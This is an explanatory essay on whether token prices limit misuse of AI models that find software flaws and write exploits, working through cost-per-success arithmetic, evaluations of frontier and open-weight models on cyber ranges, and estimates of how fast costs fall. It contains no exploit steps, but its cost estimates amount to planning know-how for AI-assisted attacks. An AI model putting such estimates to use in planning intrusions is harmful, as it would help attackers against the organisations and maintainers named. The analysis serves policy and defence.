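# Token cost as a barrier to the misuse of dangerous AI capabilities, and the reliability of published cost figures

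## What a token costs, and which cost figure answers which question

Companies that run large AI models charge for them by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Some of these models can now find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Some analysts think the tokens needed for this work cost too much for most would-be attackers. Others respond that the cost of any given job is falling so fast that this barrier will be brief or is already gone. Much of the debate relies on a few published dollar figures.

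The best known cost figures date from April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at computer security that only selected organisations got access. Four prices for its attack abilities circulated that month: $50, $2,000, $12,500 and $20,000. Readers drew opposite conclusions. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded from his own figure of $12,500 per attempt that attackers who keep paying may keep finding ways in, so defenders have to outspend them. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes complained in Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* that the coverage had left out the expense.

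The figures differ partly because they cover different things. The $50 and the $20,000 were prices for finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not want. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit, which is working code that uses the vulnerability to crash, enter or control a system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had no working remote exploit for any of them. The $12,500 was the price of one attempt on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing whether a model or a person can carry out a whole attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack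 on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

Mythos Preview runs only on machines that Anthropic or its partners control. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines, paying only for the computing.

### Three prices for the same unit

Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000. Providers charge separately for input, output and cached input. Input is the text given to the model, such as instructions, files and the results of commands. Output is the text the model writes, and it costs the most because the model generates it one token at a time. Cached input is text the model has already processed in the same session. The provider can reuse that earlier work and passes on part of the saving.

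Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives the list price of Mythos Preview, before any discounts for cached input or bulk use, as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* says that caching was available. On most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cached input, and at that rate a million cached tokens on Mythos Preview would cost $2.50. A million tokens might therefore cost $2.50, $25 or $125, depending on whether they are cached input, uncached input or output. Putting text into the cache costs 25% more than the input price if the text is to stay there for five minutes.

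The price gap between token classes has since widened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current model of the same line at $8 for input and $40 for output, and the model's cached input price is $0.20. Output now costs 200 times as much as cached input, up from 50 times. Converting a token count into dollars therefore requires knowing how many tokens fall into each class.

Price comparisons between models also depend on whether they use input or output tokens. *Compare the Cloud* reported that Mythos Preview costs more than 1,000 times as much as a small open-weight model priced at $0.11 per million tokens. That ratio is correct for output tokens, but for input tokens it is about 230.

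### Why an agent buys the same text many times

A model that attacks a system works as an agent, with a program called a harness passing its requests to a computer and returning the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a command, such as listing the files in a folder. After running a command, the harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these calls to the model. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the eightieth call has to include everything that happened in the previous seventy-nine. The exception is when the prompt gets too long and the harness replaces some of the history with a summary.

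The bill for each call is a plain sum, which Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write with four terms:

cost of a call = cached input × its price + input written to the cache × its price + other input × its price + output × its price

An invented session shows what the loop does to that sum. Suppose an agent starts from a prompt of 10,000 tokens and makes 100 calls. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 that the model writes and 1,500 that the command returns. Over the session the harness sends 10.9 million input tokens, and only 208,000 of them are new. At Mythos Preview's list prices, with cached input at a tenth of the input price, the bill looks like this:

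| Token class | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | 208,000 | $31.25 | $6.50 |
| Cached input | 10,692,000 | $2.50 | $26.73 |
| Output | 50,000 | $125.00 | $6.25 |
| Total | 10,950,000 | | $39.48 |

About 98% of the tokens are repeats, and even at a tenth of the price they make up two thirds of the bill. Without caching, the same session would cost about $279. Multiplying the total of 10.95 million tokens by the output price would give about $1,370, roughly 35 times the real bill.

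Bolin points out that caching makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The number of billed tokens still grows roughly with the square. Doubling the invented session to 200 calls brings the input to 41.8 million tokens, nearly four times as much.

Real sessions show a similar pattern. Park and colleagues analysed some 18,000 recorded sessions of people using commercial coding agents, along with their own test runs, and found that the share of cost going to cached input rose with session length, up to 73%. Among sessions with similar token counts, those with more commands cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software-repair tasks. When they looked more closely at one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the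 largest class at every stage of the work, in both tokens and dollars. A note on token use in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) makes the same point about a different kind of agent, and warns that cached and fresh tokens are not comparable as measures of computing. None of these studies is specifically about hacking, but an agent looking for a way into a network repeats the same loop.

The harness also affects the bill. On 100 coding and command-line tasks, Park and colleagues found that two popular commercial harnesses could easily cost twice as much as a bare-bones one running the same model, though the model solved about as many tasks in each. An attacker with a leaner setup than the evaluator's could therefore pay half as much for similar results, while a clumsy attacker could pay more.

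### From one run to one success

The cost so far is for a single run, but attacks often fail. Evaluators report the cost of attacks in several ways, which give very different numbers for the same experiment.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget at the highest price | most tokens a run may use × output price | What is the most that one run could cost? |
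| Cost per run | total cost of all runs ÷ number of runs | What does an attempt cost on average, successful or not? |
| Cost of the successful run | the bill for the attempt that worked | What did the winning attempt cost, leaving out the failures? |
| Expected cost per success | total cost of all runs ÷ number of successes | What should someone who can keep trying expect to spend? |

A token budget limits the total number of tokens, of every kind, that a run can use, but a run may use fewer. In one set of AISI tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Breunig's $12,500 figure is based on a token budget.

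The cost of the successful run is money actually spent, but nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Carlini and colleagues gave this warning about their own $50 figure, which they said makes sense only "with full hindsight".

For someone deciding whether to attack, the most useful of the four is usually the expected cost per success. The case for it comes from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an essay by a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Evaluators mostly report success rates, and a rate of 1% looks like failure. If a run costs $1, though, a person who keeps trying will spend $100 per success on average, and plenty of attackers have $100. When runs are alike (same task, same prices, same odds each time), the measure reduces to

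expected cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate

Irregular calculated this cost for two of its own challenges. In one, the model has to break a system that uses a cryptographic scheme incorrectly. In the other, it has to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known vulnerability.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
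|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Movement through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Quoting the successful run alone would understate the cost about 78 times for the cryptography challenge and about 135 times for the network one.

The challenge with the higher success rate has the larger understatement because its failed runs cost much more than its successful ones. A successful run stops at the goal, while a failing run can continue until it hits the evaluator's limit, which was 100 steps for the cryptography challenge and 1,000 for the network one. The network challenge takes about 24 runs per success, and the average run costs 5.6 times as much as a successful one, so each success costs about 135 times as much as the successful run alone. For the cryptography challenge, the same two numbers are 59 and 1.3. Bai and colleagues saw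 something similar in ordinary programming, where models generally used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved.

The $965 therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choice of limit. An attacker who stopped unpromising runs sooner might pay much less, provided that few successes come late. Irregular itself objects to fixed step limits because the results then reflect both what the model can do and where the tester happened to stop. It prefers limits based on what the relevant attackers can spend.

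The expected cost is also an average, so an unlucky attacker would pay more. If runs are independent and each has a 1.7% chance of success, 59 runs cost $224 and give about a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs, which cost about $670.

The last digit is also unreliable because the success rate may rest on very few runs. Irregular does not give the number of runs behind its percentages, but 4.16% is consistent with one success in 24. If so, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and at $40.18 a run the expected cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to about $38,000. If there are no successes, the expected cost is undefined, and it is more useful to report how much the tester spent before stopping. Irregular contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one that the tester dropped after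 $2.

The formula also assumes that an attacker can try again and that another attempt costs only tokens. Irregular thinks this fairly describes criminals who attack many systems at once and don't mind which ones they get into. It is a poor description of a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to get into one particular live system. A failed attempt on that system may alert the defenders or permanently close the way in, so the chance of success in the first few attempts can matter more than the price of a hundred attempts.

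Because prices change, Irregular suggests that evaluators could publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost later. Readers would need a separate count for each class of token, because ten million tokens on Mythos Preview cost $25 if they are all cached input and $1,250 if they are all output.

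## The case that expense limits who can attack

The argument that expense protects the public starts from the fact that people cannot carry out attacks they cannot afford, however capable the model. Hard attacks take a great many tokens, and an attacker pays again for every failed run and every new target. Most people who would like to break into computers have little to spend, so a high price keeps most of them out and leaves the capability to governments and a few rich criminal groups. Price is also appealing as a barrier because nobody has to enforce it. An attacker may trick a provider's safety filter or use a downloaded model, which has no provider, but somebody still has to pay for the computing.

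### Who makes the argument

In the Compare the Cloud article, Mark Beare calls cost a natural throttle on AI hacking, because looking for vulnerabilities means scanning code with hundreds of thousands of files, along with browsers, operating systems and infrastructure. He argues that attackers have to weigh a model's quality against its price just as companies do, so nobody will casually run a frontier model against the whole internet. He accepts that cost will limit attackers less as prices fall. The article also reports a test by the security company AISLE in which eight cheaper models all identified a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had found. It presents this as good news for defenders, who could afford to scan widely, but attackers can download small models too, so the result weakens Beare's argument.

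Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the most general version of the argument, which isn't specific to hacking. AI companies can improve results by using more computing to train a model or more each time someone uses it (called inference), for instance by letting it reason for longer. Ord asks what would happen if training stalled at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while inference per task grew a hundredfold. Someone who stole a model's weights (its parameters) would save only the cost of training a model of that level, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for inference. Open-weight models would become less dangerous for the same reason. Richer users would also get better answers, which was hardly true when everyone paid about a dollar a day for the same assistant.

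Ord expects extra inference to help with tasks whose solutions are easy to check and tasks that take people a long time, and writing an exploit is often both. But two of his conditions fit attackers badly. First, he says inference would make up most of a thief's costs if the thief used the model at close to the scale of a leading commercial service, and someone with a single target would use it far less. Second, models have kept improving at a fixed budget. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22, with up to 100 million tokens for each, so a thief who took the newer model would gain a good deal.

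The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers the divide between countries the important one. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (IAPS, 2026) describes computing power as an advantage for well-resourced adversaries, above all states. A state with enough computing power could search a target's software for new flaws when it needed them, instead of stockpiling them. IAPS therefore wants the United States to enforce its export controls, to limit the computing power rivals have for such searches. It also expects the most autonomous attack systems to spread to criminals and less capable states as costs fall.

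Breunig starts from the same premises but concludes that defenders have to outspend attackers, not that few attackers can pay. Cheaper tokens wouldn't end this spending race, because both sides could buy more of them. In his view, the market value of an exploit determines the necessary spending. He expects widely used open-source software to do well, since the companies that depend on it can share the cost of checking it. IAPS is less hopeful about that. A high price can keep out defenders as well as attackers, since most open-source maintainers lack the money to look for flaws, and independent researchers are unlikely to spend thousands of dollars on computing to report bugs for little or no reward.

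### Why each further gain costs more

The best evidence for all these versions comes from tests that AISI and Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that the models could work for much longer than evaluators usually allow, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. At AISI, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

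To see the effect on cost, suppose a model solves 5 out of 100 hacking tasks when it can use 2 million tokens on each, and solves 5 more each time that token limit doubles. AISI gives a similar illustration, in which a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. Suppose also that tokens cost $1 per million, about what the security researcher Sean Heelan paid to have models write exploits (*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, 2026).

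| Tasks solved out of 100 | Tokens allowed per task | Cost of a full-length run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 million | $2 |
| 10 | 4 million | $4 |
| 20 | 16 million | $16 |
| 30 | 64 million | $64 |
| 50 | about 1 billion | about $1,000 |
| 80 | about 66 billion | about $66,000 |

Going from 20 tasks to 50 adds about $1,000 to the cost of a run, while the next 30 tasks add about $65,000. The last two rows extend the line far beyond the budgets in AISI's tests, and a real curve could well flatten before it gets that far.

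On a curve like this, even large price cuts help only modestly. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the same money buys 3.3 more doublings, or about 17 more tasks out of 100. *Agent economics*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that an agent has a half-life, a task length at which it succeeds half the time, and that its chance of success halves again with each further stretch of that length. With a half-life of two hours, the agent would complete a four-hour task one time in four and a twenty-hour task about one time in a thousand. The agent's cost per success then grows exponentially with task length, while a human's wages grow only in proportion to it, so cheaper tokens hardly change which tasks are worth giving to the agent.

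A longer half-life, though, greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through its corporate network, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In this simple model, that success rate corresponds to a half-life of about eleven and a half hours. Increasing the half-life from two hours to eleven and a half cuts the expected number of attempts from about a thousand to three or four, which helps an attacker more than any plausible discount on tokens would.

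Someone short of money might also try many short runs instead of one long one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a budget this way helps least on tasks where the agent's environment changes as it acts. Their comparison covered programming and mathematics, but a hacking agent's environment also changes as it acts, so some attacks probably need a long run.

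### Bigger jobs and diminishing returns

The table follows a single model as its user gives it harder tasks. Costs follow a different pattern when the comparison is between tasks of different lengths, each done by whichever model needs the fewest tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. When the human time doubled, the tokens increased by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. AISI roughly estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. Tasks varied a lot around this trend, and Bai and colleagues found only a weak link in ordinary programming, where 6.7% of tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

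Long attacks do need many tokens, which is a premise of the throttle argument, but token use grows roughly in proportion to the length of the attack, as a human hacker's wages would. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this proportional growth from diminishing returns. Redwood argues that an agent's cost stays at a constant fraction of a human's up to a certain task length. Past that length, returns level off and each improvement takes more and more compute. More capable models reach this point at longer task lengths.

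Ord and the AI safety research organisation Redwood disagree about which effect dominates at the frontier. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated what agents cost per hour of human work replaced, using a chart from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can handle. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical and $350 at the limit of its ability, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Ord saw moderate evidence that new abilities may be impractically expensive when they first appear and become affordable only later. He warned that he had data on few models and that the chart may have overstated OpenAI's prices.

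Redwood Research replied that agents' cost relative to humans had not risen across successive frontier models. When it capped spending on each task at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of tasks models could do still doubled about every three months. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, that cap would be $3.75 for each hour of human work. Both analyses are about software work in general, but if Redwood's result carries over to hacking, the delay Ord expects between a capability appearing and ordinary attackers affording it would be short.

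### Ten dollars a run

In the AISI tests that provide the best evidence that expense limits attackers, runs averaged about $10 and none reached $60. Even the tasks that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens therefore cost less than $60 per run. In Irregular's tests, runs could cost less than $1 on easier challenges, and they cost up to $20 on medium and most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Costs that grow exponentially from such a low starting point stay affordable for a long time, since going from $60 to $10,000 takes more than seven doublings.

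A larger token budget lets a model do more. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking task that current frontier models can complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is a big gain in capability, but at $1 per million tokens, the larger budget costs only $50, compared with $2.50 for the smaller one.

Heelan had agents write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and they produced more than 40 that worked. He concluded that the number of tokens a group can use will soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. In his own tests, he wrote, "the limiting factor was my budget, not the models". Yet the hardest exploit took 50 million tokens, a little over three hours and about $50, or nearer $150 counting the other agents he ran in parallel. Most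 would-be attackers could afford that. Heelan cautions that the equivalent programs inside Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times more complex, and he did not measure what exploits for those would cost.

The low figures also come from narrow tasks with one target and a clear goal. Trying 10,000 targets at $10 each would cost $100,000, and Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6. The price of a single run doesn't rule out a poor attacker with one target in mind, but that attacker couldn't afford to run the same agent against everyone. The evidence therefore supports Beare's point about breadth better than the broader claim that hard attacks are unaffordable.

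### What tokens cannot buy

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, objects that money is the wrong thing to measure. His *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work* (2026) disputes Breunig's analogy to cryptocurrencies that use proof of work, in which computers compete to guess a number that meets a mathematical condition. Enough guesses will always find one, so the side with more computing power eventually wins. Antirez thinks looking for bugs is different, because a program has only so many meaningful states and a model can generate only so many useful ideas about them. After enough runs the model repeats itself, and from then on its intelligence is the limit.

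Antirez's example is a bug that Mythos Preview found in the OpenBSD operating system. Understanding it requires combining three facts: the code doesn't check the start of a range, a number can overflow, and together these lead the program into a branch its programmers thought it could never reach in that state. Antirez tried weaker models, which sometimes flagged the missing check or the overflow. In his view, they were matching familiar patterns and didn't understand why the combination was dangerous. Somewhat better models were less likely to report a bug, because they made fewer false claims but still missed the real problem. If he is right, a weak model won't find this bug however much an attacker spends.

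His evidence is informal, with no count of runs, but other research supports a weaker version of the claim. AISI and Irregular found that older models gained less from long runs than newer ones. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which looks at agents that train other models, reports that extra tokens improved results on easier tasks. On harder tasks, the agents mostly used the extra tokens to refine a strategy they had already chosen, even when the task needed a different one. Ord had also warned that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau.

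Up to that plateau, money can partly make up for a weaker model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a trade-off between training and inference that works only within a range. On one test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with about a tenth of the computing needed about ten times as many tokens to match the scores of models trained with more. Purpose-built software can also help. IAPS cites work in which Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, used such software to complete simulated network attacks and outperformed larger models that lacked it. Antirez is probably right about bugs that a model cannot understand, but his argument does not cover every attack a weaker model might attempt.

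The spending race also looks less decisive. Breunig wrote that none of the models showed diminishing returns at 100 million tokens, but AISI had made the weaker claim that they continued to make progress. IAPS reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so ten times the spending bought at most about 1.6 times the result. In the example above, an attacker with a hundred times as much money would solve about 33 more tasks out of 100, while the poorer attacker would still solve all the easier ones.

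If model quality matters most, access to a good model matters more than the ability to pay for tokens. The access barrier has also weakened. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses the assessment, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously break into a weakly defended company network.

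Anyone who downloads such a model still has to pay to run it, so a narrower form of Ord's argument applies. AISI estimates that a week's worth of expert work takes billions of tokens. At Heelan's $1 per million, each attempt costs thousands of dollars, before counting failures, and the bill multiplies with the number of targets. At that price, a state may still be able to keep working on a well-defended target when a lone attacker can afford only a few tries. The expense does much less to stop the lone attacker from going after an easy target.

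## The case that falling costs remove the limit

People who doubt that expense will hold attackers back for long can accept that a new capability may well be too expensive for most attackers when it first appears, but they deny that it stays expensive. If the cost of a given job keeps falling steeply, an attack that only a government can afford this year may be within a criminal group's budget next year and a student's the year after. Price would then delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. The research group Epoch AI draws a similar inference about AI in general, on the condition that prices keep falling as they have.

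Each attempt at the week-long attack described in the previous section costs thousands of dollars. If costs fell tenfold a year, an attempt would cost hundreds of dollars after one year and tens of dollars after two. The argument therefore depends on how fast costs actually fall, and on whether the cost of hacking falls as fast as the cost of other work.

### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out how falling costs affect rich and poor developers. They looked at the cost of training a model, which they break into two steps. Money buys computing operations, and operations produce performance:

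performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the hardware step, which improves as chips get faster and cheaper, and f_a is the algorithmic step, which improves as researchers find better training methods. Together they can cut costs quickly. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Such improvements reduce the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also let a given amount of money buy more performance (the performance effect), which helps the richest developers as well. Unless performance has a ceiling, those developers keep their lead and discover each new capability first. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software flaws, to appear first in the models of the largest investors and then spread.

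On this account, both sides of the dispute could be right, but at different times. Expense limits who can use a new capability, and that limit weakens over time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could help defenders in the meantime by using their models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. How much this helps depends on how long other developers take to catch up.

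An attacker rarely needs to train a model, so the relevant cost is that of running one. The same reasoning applies to this cost, because better chips and methods lower it too. Pilz and colleagues also point out that when a developer releases a model's parameters, everyone else can skip the cost of training it.

Their model assumes that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, which may be wrong for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that training became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If so, small developers gained much less than large ones. That would slow a criminal group training its own model, but not one that downloads somebody else's.

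Once a model can reliably break into a badly defended network, a better model adds little against that network, so an attacker with an older model is at hardly any disadvantage. Ceilings like this could help poorer attackers catch up, but there may be no such ceiling against a target whose defenders keep improving.

### Where the savings come from

The most visible saving is in list prices, which are about 68% lower for Mythos 5.2 than for Mythos Preview, for both input and output. An agent's bill may have fallen further, because most of it is for cached input, whose price probably fell from $2.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. If so, and if writing to the cache still costs 25% more than ordinary input, the hypothetical 100-call session from the first section would cost about $6.20 instead of $39.48, or about 84% less.

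This saving came from switching to a newer model, as most savings do. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Tracking a single model's price over that period would therefore have missed most of the savings.

Needing fewer attempts also saves money. A model that succeeds ten times as often cuts the expected cost per success tenfold, even at the same price per run. For Irregular's cryptography challenge, that would mean about $22 per success instead of $224. The real saving could be larger, since using a better model also means spending less on long runs that fail.

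Newer models can also finish a task with fewer tokens, but many use more because they write out long chains of reasoning before they act. When a new model uses more tokens, the fall in price per token overstates the saving on the task.

Prices have fallen because of better software, better chips and more competition. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. Any company with the right hardware can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. The researchers divided the rate at which open-weight prices fell for a given quality of answer by the rate at which hardware got cheaper. This left a fall by a factor of about three a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs. The estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency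 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives it as 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4 times a year. Multiplying this by the earlier rate gives a gain of roughly 4.5 times a year, without any cut in sellers' profits. This figure matters for attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, because they don't benefit from a price war between AI companies.

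Chips may now be improving faster at running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate accounts for memory and for communication between chips, which both affect how many agents a set of chips can run. But it measures supply, and prices may not fall if demand grows just as fast.

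### How fast prices have fallen

Published estimates of how fast costs fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers held different things fixed and used prices that covered different things.

The fastest declines are in token prices. Epoch AI tracked the price of a million tokens on the cheapest model that could match a given older model on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or comparisons. Across 21 combinations of older model and benchmark, covering six benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of about 50.

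GPT-4, released in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. By December 2024, a small model, Phi 4, answered 53% correctly at $0.12 per million tokens. Those two prices alone imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 27 per year. Epoch AI's published rate for this comparison is 40 because it comes from a line fitted through the prices of six models, which starts above the first model's actual price and ends below the last one's.

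The most extreme rates come from short periods. Matching GPT-4o on the same science questions cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 in December 2024, about 60 times less after seven months. The price would have to keep falling at the same pace for another five months to drop 900-fold in a year. Epoch AI itself warns that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

Gundlach and colleagues priced the whole job. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted a regression:

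log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time

The coefficient c measures how cost changes over time at constant performance. Performance is measured on a transformed scale, on which going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on science questions and competition mathematics. The rate for software repair looked similar but was much less certain, because it was based on only 19 models, compared with 93 for the science questions.

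The paper gives three reasons why its rates of price decline are lower than Epoch AI's. It counts the extra tokens that newer models use, leaves out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and covers many more models. Its rate was almost half as high when it included every model instead of only the best-value ones. The higher rate, for the best-value models, is closer to what an attacker who shops around will see.

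Costs also fell faster for higher levels of performance. On the science questions, the cost of scoring in the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. If hacking follows the same pattern, the most advanced abilities, which worry people most, would also get cheaper fastest. The researchers suggest that the techniques for making capable models cheaper may differ from those for weak ones, but they do not test this.

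In September 2026 Epoch AI published a newer figure, which has costs falling 13-fold a year. Zhu says the underlying study tracks the cheapest way to reach a given performance since 2023, across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. This reflects an attacker's options better than a token price does, because an attacker can also choose how much reasoning a model does.

Zhu's own rate is far lower. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one estimate of each model's capability, then estimated how the list price per token for a given level of capability changed across all the models on sale. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable choices about measurement error and benchmarks gave annual factors from 1.4 to 2.4. The price did not fall between January and July 2026.

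| Source | What the price covers | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | a million tokens on the cheapest model that reaches a given score | to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median about 50 |
| Epoch AI, newer figure | the cheapest way to reach a given performance | since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a full benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
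| Zhu | a million tokens at a given capability, across the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.7 times |

Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while an attacker needs only the cheapest model that works. But in his data, even the prices of the cheapest models above a modest level of capability fell only 1.6-fold a year, and those above a higher level fell 2.3-fold. These prices also leave out discounts for cached input, which an agent depends on. In the one group for which he had usage data, 56 models in 2025, prices fell about 7-fold a year, or about 21-fold when weighted by usage. That group is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that buyers' costs may have fallen faster than the index.

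The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also contained a result for the price of a completed task, which the November revision withdraws. The original period ended in August, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and most of that month's apparent fall came from the change of source. The task prices also relied on token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. In the revised version, the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. They cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's newer figure, so they cannot refute it.

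For an attacker, the most reasonable estimate is that the cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, since both ends of that range are based on the cost of doing a job by a cheap route. Zhu's index did not fall in early 2026, which is a good reason not to assume that the pace will continue. None of these studies measured hacking, however.

### Cheaper models that can hack

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave prices for hacking itself. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher that had been used incorrectly, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched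 a closed model from five months earlier. On cyber ranges, which are longer than these tasks, the gap was nearly seven months. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

AISI then compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open-weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
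| Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

Because no attempts failed, the cost per run is also the expected cost per success, which avoids the main mistake in comparing attack prices. But the comparison leaves out every task on which either model ever failed, and those are the tasks where a stronger model would be worth its higher price. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it had run the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

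These pairs show that someone with an easy hacking task could save between half and nearly all of the cost by using an open-weight model released a few months later. Annual rates calculated from them would be misleading. A ratio of 2.5 over four months works out at about 15 times a year, and a ratio of 45 over five months at about 9,000, but the second figure mainly reflects how little DeepSeek charges.

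Longer attacks give less reason to expect such savings. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, roughly half as much as one with Opus 4.6, but a cost per success can't be calculated from runs that never reach the goal. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month suggests that at least one open-weight model soon came close enough to those two to be able to break into a weakly defended company network.

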